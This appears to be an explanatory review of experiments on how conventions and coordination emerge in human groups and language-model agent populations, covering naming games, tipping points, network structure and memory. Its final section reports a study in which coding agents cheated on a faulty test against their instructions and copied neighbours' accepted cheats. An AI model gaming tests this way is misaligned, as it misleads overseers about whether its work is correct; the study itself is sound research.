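Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The spontaneous emergence of conventions*, asked people on a network to name a picture of a face. Players earned money when they gave the same name as their partner and lost money when they did not, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *the name game* (2015). Different parts of the network settled on different names when people met only a few neighbours, but a single name took over when anyone could meet anyone.

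In a group where anyone can meet anyone, two people who have just agreed on a name are unlikely to meet again soon, so no part of the group can establish its own name early. Once one name is slightly ahead, everyone hears it more often. On a local network, the same few people keep meeting and confirm each other's choice before they hear what people elsewhere have chosen.

Priniski, Linford and colleagues (2026), in *Network structure shapes consensus dynamics through individual decisions*, repeated the game as part of a larger experiment with 1,040 people in 26 groups. Each person played 40 rounds, either with their four nearest neighbours (local networks) or with anyone in the group (mixed groups). The researchers measured agreement by the odds of giving the most common name (the share of people who gave it divided by the share who did not). In their statistical model, these odds grew by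 about 9 percent per round in mixed groups but only about 1 percent on local networks. By the end, about 80 percent of players in both conditions were repeating their own previous name, but players on local networks had settled on different names.

Other groups in the experiment wrote hashtags about the Fukushima nuclear disaster. The odds of giving the most common hashtag grew by about 5 percent per round in mixed groups and 2 percent on local networks, so mixing made much less difference. Players kept trying new hashtags for longer, probably because #Tsunami and #Nuclear mean different things, whereas Emily and Taylor are equally good names for a stranger's face. Results from the naming game therefore apply best to choices that people don't already have opinions about.

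### How many committed people it takes

Once a name has taken over, nobody gains by abandoning it alone. In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested whether a minority could overturn such a convention by always using a different name. The minority worked for the experimenters, and the other players could not tell whether their partner was one of them. Minorities that reached about 25 percent of the group changed the convention, and smaller ones failed.

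A small model shows why the change can be so sudden. Suppose everyone meets everyone, and each ordinary agent uses the name that most of its last three partners used. If a share *p* of the population uses the new name, at least two of an agent's last three partners used it with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. If a share *c* is committed to the new name, the share using it next is therefore

*c* + (1 − *c*)(3*p*² − 2*p*³).

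When *c* is 10 percent, the new name spreads to about 17 percent of the population and stops, but at 12 percent everyone ends up using it. The tipping point is exactly 1/9, or about 11 percent. If agents remember five partners instead of three, the tipping point rises to about 16.5 percent, because an agent is less likely to meet a majority of committed partners by chance.

The tipping point probably varies between populations. Theoretical models put it between 10 and 40 percent, and some observational studies of language and social change report that minorities as small as 0.3 percent have succeeded.

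### Language models that favour a name together

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran the game with populations of 24 language-model agents, all copies of the same model. Randomly paired agents each chose one of ten letters. Each agent gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. The prompt included the agent's last five meetings but not the fact that the agent belonged to a population.

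All four models tested reached a population-wide convention. Three did so within about 15 rounds, where a round is enough meetings for the whole population to take part. Populations of up to 200 agents also agreed on a convention. Some letters became the convention far more often than others, and the most common ones differed between models.

Individual preferences partly explain which convention a population adopts. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly picked A from the start, and A always became the convention. But a population can favour a letter even when its members start out neutral. In one test, Llama 3.1 agents chose between Q and M. With no history, they picked M 50.8 percent of the time, which does not differ significantly from half. By the third meeting they picked it 56.3 percent of the time, and M usually became the convention.

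After one meeting, agents kept their letter 99.4 percent of the time if the letters had matched and switched 97.3 percent of the time if they had not. If agents had always followed this rule, neither letter could have won, because a Q-player and an M-player who met would swap letters, leaving the number of agents on each letter the same. The outcome therefore depends on how agents combine the latest meeting with earlier ones, and here they favored M. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 85 percent of the time. With the letters reversed, it chose Q only 45 percent of the time. Testing a single agent with an empty history would not reveal this preference.

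The same preference affects how easily committed agents can overturn a convention. Only a few were needed to replace a letter that the model disfavoured, but many more to replace one it favoured. Depending on the model and the letter, committed agents had to make up between 2 and 67 percent of the population. Populations of Llama 3.1 agents sometimes abandoned the disfavoured letter without any committed agents.

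The 2 percent figure comes from Llama 3 in populations of 48, so it represents a single agent. These agents remembered only three meetings, while the other models' agents remembered five, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But short memory alone probably doesn't explain such a low figure, because the small model above still has a tipping point of 11 percent when memory is short.

### Have the models simply read about the game?

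Barrie and Törnberg objected that language models may recognise the naming game from their training data and reproduce its known result. They also argued that agents trivially reach consensus if they keep using a name that worked. The original team responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) by asking several models whether they thought they were playing against one opponent or a whole population. Every model answered one opponent in all five repetitions.

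An agent with a single partner can sensibly keep the first name that works. If everyone in a population did this regardless of what happened later, pairs that had matched on different names would never agree. Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude that the agents were responding to their experience in the game rather than reproducing an outcome they already knew.

This answers the stronger version of the objection. Models may still have learned from their training data to keep a name that works and otherwise copy their partner. But agents following only this rule would just swap names, so it does not make consensus trivial. The collective preferences differ between models and concern arbitrary letters, so they are also hard to attribute to published accounts of the game.

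### Memory on different networks

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, put agents based on Gemini 2.0 Flash on eight fixed networks of 16, where every agent had three neighbours. Four networks were "decentralised", with short paths and few triangles. The other four were "centralised", meaning that they had tight clusters or long paths between distant agents, although no agent had more links than the rest.

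The agents chose from ten letters and remembered their last two, five or ten meetings. In each round, one random pair of neighbours met, so each agent had about 200 meetings in a full run of 1,600 rounds. There were 18 runs for each combination of network and memory length, 432 in all. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert counted a run as settled once the number of letters in use no longer rose noticeably above its final level, even if more than one letter remained in use.

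| Network | Meetings remembered | Rounds to settle | Matches at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 2 | 419 | 99.6% |
| Decentralised | 10 | 615 | 85.2% |
| Centralised | 2 | 926 | 94.2% |
| Centralised | 10 | 190 | 89.1% |

With longer memory, decentralised networks settled more slowly and centralised ones settled almost five times as fast. Both kinds of network ended up with more letters in use. Clusters in the fast centralised networks had settled on different letters and stopped changing, so the faster settling did not mean that the whole network had agreed sooner.

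An agent that remembers two meetings and has seen only X becomes undecided after one meeting with a Y-player. An agent that remembers ten needs five such meetings. On a decentralised network, where agents meet a variety of letters, agents with long memories are slower to drop old letters, which delays agreement. In a cluster, the same few neighbours keep repeating one letter, so a long memory soon fills with it and a few outside meetings don't change the agent's choice. Agents with short memories waver at the borders between clusters, so the population takes longer to settle, but one letter can replace another.

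This fits the theory of cohesive groups, in which a group can keep its own name if all names have the same payoff and each member has at least two of their three neighbours in the group. On all eight networks, agents who linked different parts of the network matched their partners less often than others, and longer memory increased this disadvantage.

### Learning from what partners did

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert compared the agents' choices with two learning rules. Under fictitious play, an agent assumes that partners will choose each letter as often as they did in the interactions it remembers, and picks the letter most likely to match. Under reinforcement learning, it picks the letter that has earned it the most per use.

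Suppose an agent has played M twice and both partners played Y. Under fictitious play, it should choose Y, which has an expected payoff of 100. Under reinforcement learning, M is worth −50 and the other nine letters are all worth 0 because the agent has never tried them, so it has no reason to prefer Y to the other eight. After a mismatch, the agent can see which letter would have worked, but only fictitious play uses this information.

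Fictitious play predicted the choices better than learning from one's own payoffs did at every memory length, especially when agents remembered only two meetings. An agent with that little history has tried at most two letters, so it can learn little from its own payoffs. The prompt may also have contributed, because it told agents to decide which letter was most likely to succeed next, which is close to telling them to use fictitious play. A prompt that showed only the agent's own choices and payoffs would have tested whether models can learn from those alone.

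Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also gave 240 of the agents' histories to two other models. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the same choice as Gemini in 95 percent of cases, and GPT-4o-mini in 94 percent. This suggests that the decision rule is widespread, but whole populations of those models might not end up the same way, since a small departure from neutrality was enough to determine the convention in the Q and M game.

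### Pairing agents that already agree

In *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (Saab and Abdallah, 2026), the network changed from round to round. Ten agents, drawn from four small models, chose among ten made-up labels for 200 rounds. The software read each model's probability of choosing each label and paired only agents whose probabilities had been similar in the previous round. Agents without a similar enough partner sat out the round.

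This rule keeps agents with different preferences apart and leaves some agents out of the game for long periods. Saab and Abdallah separated these two effects by changing one at a time.

| How the software paired agents | Runs with everyone on one label in the last round | Average share of pairs with the same label |
|---|---|---|
| Similar agents only | 21 of 189 | 33% |
| Same agents took part, partners shuffled | 31 of 189 | 39% |
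| Same number of pairs, random agents and partners | 78 of 189 | 61% |
| Similar agents, but everyone took part | 0 of 27 | 25% |

Two changes to the pairing rule separate the effect of who meets whom from the effect of who takes part. The first shuffled partners among the same participants, and the second spread the same number of meetings over all the agents. Both changes helped, the second more than the first. Under the original rule, the agent left out for longest in a run typically went about 133 rounds without a partner, compared with 20 when participation was random.

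The increase from 21 to 31 is fairly weak evidence by itself. Even counting only the 126 runs in each condition in which agents had a memory, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in eight if the runs were independent. The other tests are more convincing. No run ever reached agreement when everyone took part but the software still matched similar agents. In populations of only the larger model Qwen2.5-32B, all ten agents found partners in every round, yet none of 126 runs with similar partners and a memory reached agreement even briefly. Under each of the other pairing methods, all 18 runs reached agreement and kept it.

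None of the 63 runs without memory ended in agreement in any of the first three conditions, because an agent cannot adjust to its partners' labels if it sees no record of them. In the 21 successful runs with similar partners, the agents agreed at the end but had not stayed in agreement for the last 20 rounds.

The models also differed in how well they kept a convention. Populations of Qwen2.5-14B reached agreement in all 72 comparable runs and lost it in every one, while populations of Qwen2.5-32B lost it in only three and later recovered. The smaller model gave much more weight to its latest meeting, so a single meeting with a different label could undo an established convention. After two meetings with one label and then one with another, it favoured the latest label 92 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for the larger model.

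A link between two agents spreads a convention only if the agent at the other end responds to what it sees. In one mixed population, two agents based on a model called Yi repeatedly ended up using one label and the other eight agents another, although the two groups met often. When an agent based on another model used a different label, the Yi agent it met adopted that label at most 3 percent of the time. Yet populations of only Yi agents usually agreed on a label.

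Agreement is not always desirable. In one experiment, six agents discussed hard multiple-choice questions by showing each other only their answers. Pairing them at random produced more unanimous correct answers than pairing similar agents (14 percent versus 8 percent), but also more unanimous wrong ones (28 percent versus 18 percent). Average accuracy stayed at about a third.

### Is a model that follows instructions self-interested?

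Flint Ashery and colleagues asked their agents to maximise their own points, and Mehdizadeh and Hilbert called this the agent's "sole objective". In game theory, an agent counts as self-interested if its choices are consistent with pursuing its own payoff, whether or not it wants anything. Agents whose choices fit fictitious play meet this standard.

Points are worth nothing to a language model outside the prompt. The experiments show how models pursue an assigned score, but they cannot show what the models would pursue without that instruction. Flint Ashery and colleagues also asked the model to predict a player's next move, as if watching the game from outside, and counted its prediction as the agent's move. The model was therefore arguably closer to an adviser than a player.

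The naming game is also a poor test of self-interest because both partners always get the same score. An agent that maximised only its partner's score would make the same choices as one that maximised only its own. Giving agents different favourite names, as Broere and colleagues gave people different favourite colours, would distinguish the two. If the agents were maximising their own scores, swapping their payoffs should swap their choices. Such a test would be more relevant to group formation than further evidence that models can agree when they have no reason to disagree.

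### Colouring and pairing with messages

Other experiments give language models an openly shared goal and let neighbours exchange messages. *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on five tasks in networks of 4, 8 or 16 agents. After a few rounds of messages, all the agents gave their final answers at the same time. A run counted as solved only if every answer fitted the task's requirements.

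| Model | Colouring | Forming pairs | Agreeing on 0 or 1 | All five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62% | 75% | 99% | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58% | 55% | 100% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32% | 36% | 85% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5% | 12% | 99% | 45% |

This colouring task is easier than the one Kearns and colleagues gave to students, because the agents have one more colour than the largest number of neighbours any agent has. Each agent can therefore always find a colour that none of its neighbours is using. If the agents chose one at a time, they could never get stuck. But two neighbours may choose the same free colour at once, so they must agree beforehand on who takes which. Grötschla and colleagues found that agents often settled on a strategy too late to carry it out, or followed one without telling their neighbours. They also tended to accept what neighbours told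 them, even when it was wrong. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the success rate fell to nearly zero on networks of 100 agents.

Rachmut, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination*, tried to improve coordination by giving agents some or all of a standard algorithm. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash agents on 15 networks of 16 agents. In the colouring task, agents without help had a typical error equivalent to about two and a half conflicting links, and instructions for the individual steps reduced this to less than one. The complete algorithm helped less with colouring and made pairing worse than no help did. An ordinary program running the same algorithm solved every network, so anyone who can specify the task exactly has little reason to use language models for it.

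### Why models keep changing their answers

*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compares language models with people in a game in which players cannot message each other. Each player submits a number, and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round, everyone learns whether the total was too high or too low and, in half the games, by how much.

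Suppose three players' total is 30 below the target. If each adds 30, the total will be 60 too high. They can reach the target if each adds 10, or if one adds 30 and the other two add nothing. As with agents who keep swapping actions because they all revise at once, the group does better when some members change little or not at all.

People corrected about 77 percent of the error on average, while the models corrected about 139 percent. In the example, people would end up 7 short and the models 12 too high. Either response would still bring the total closer if repeated, so the average overcorrection cannot fully explain the models' difficulty. The models also kept changing their numbers when the group's total was nearly right. No model ever kept the same number for an entire game, but in groups of ten or more, 19 percent of people did, which left fewer players to coordinate.

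People also improved over successive games, while the models barely did. But in groups of two or three who learned only the direction of the error, DeepSeek-V3 agents told to reason step by step needed fewer rounds than people, an average of 6.7 compared with 9.3.

Maini and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-14B to repeat its previous number more often. Groups did best with an intermediate tendency to repeat, because agents that always changed their numbers disrupted one another and agents that almost never did could not correct the total. This suggests that training can reduce the constant switching, at least in this game.

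### Cheating that spreads between neighbours

Most of the models in these experiments are small or old by the standards of late 2026:

| Experiment | Models |
|---|---|
| Flint Ashery and colleagues | Llama 2, 3 and 3.1 with 70 billion parameters; Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Mehdizadeh and Hilbert | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Saab and Abdallah | TinyLlama, Yi-1.5, Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, with 1.1 to 32 billion parameters |
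| Grötschla and colleagues | Ten models from 2024 and 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Rachmut and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Maini and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1, Llama 3.3, Gemini 2.0 Flash |

Newer models might keep better track of a group's history or recognise that they belong to a population, so the exact success rates and tipping points may be out of date.

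Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5, on a different problem. Agents wrote code that had to pass several tests, one of which was faulty. They could pass the faulty test only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. An honest agent could instead submit correct code that failed that test, or report the fault.

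Vaid built 12 networks of 256 GPT-5.6 Luna agents. Each agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent always cheated and 64 others were planted to be always honest. Among the rest, the cheating rate was 11 percent in the first round after the cheat appeared and 30 percent three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent of the time for agents with none.

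Neighbours may behave alike for other reasons, such as working in the same network under the same conditions, but Vaid also ran experiments that directly varied what an agent saw. Showing an agent one cheat that the system had accepted raised cheating from 44 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This ranking may not hold elsewhere, since Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 in work by Hu and colleagues that Vaid cites.

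Cheating in these networks is not a convention in the sense of the naming game, because an agent's code does not pass more easily when its neighbours cheat too. An agent can learn from a neighbour's cheat how to pass the test, and may also infer that cheating is allowed. Both effects seem to matter, because agents copied the same cheat much less often when the record marked it as rejected, but most still copied it.

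One example of cheating is often enough for an agent to copy it, so long-range links should help cheating spread, as they do for other behaviours with a low threshold. Cheating did reach more agents on random networks (34 percent) than on clustered ones (26 percent), but with only 12 networks the difference could easily be due to chance. Warnings from the honest agents held cheating to 12 percent after three rounds, compared with 30 percent when those agents stayed silent. All 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem.
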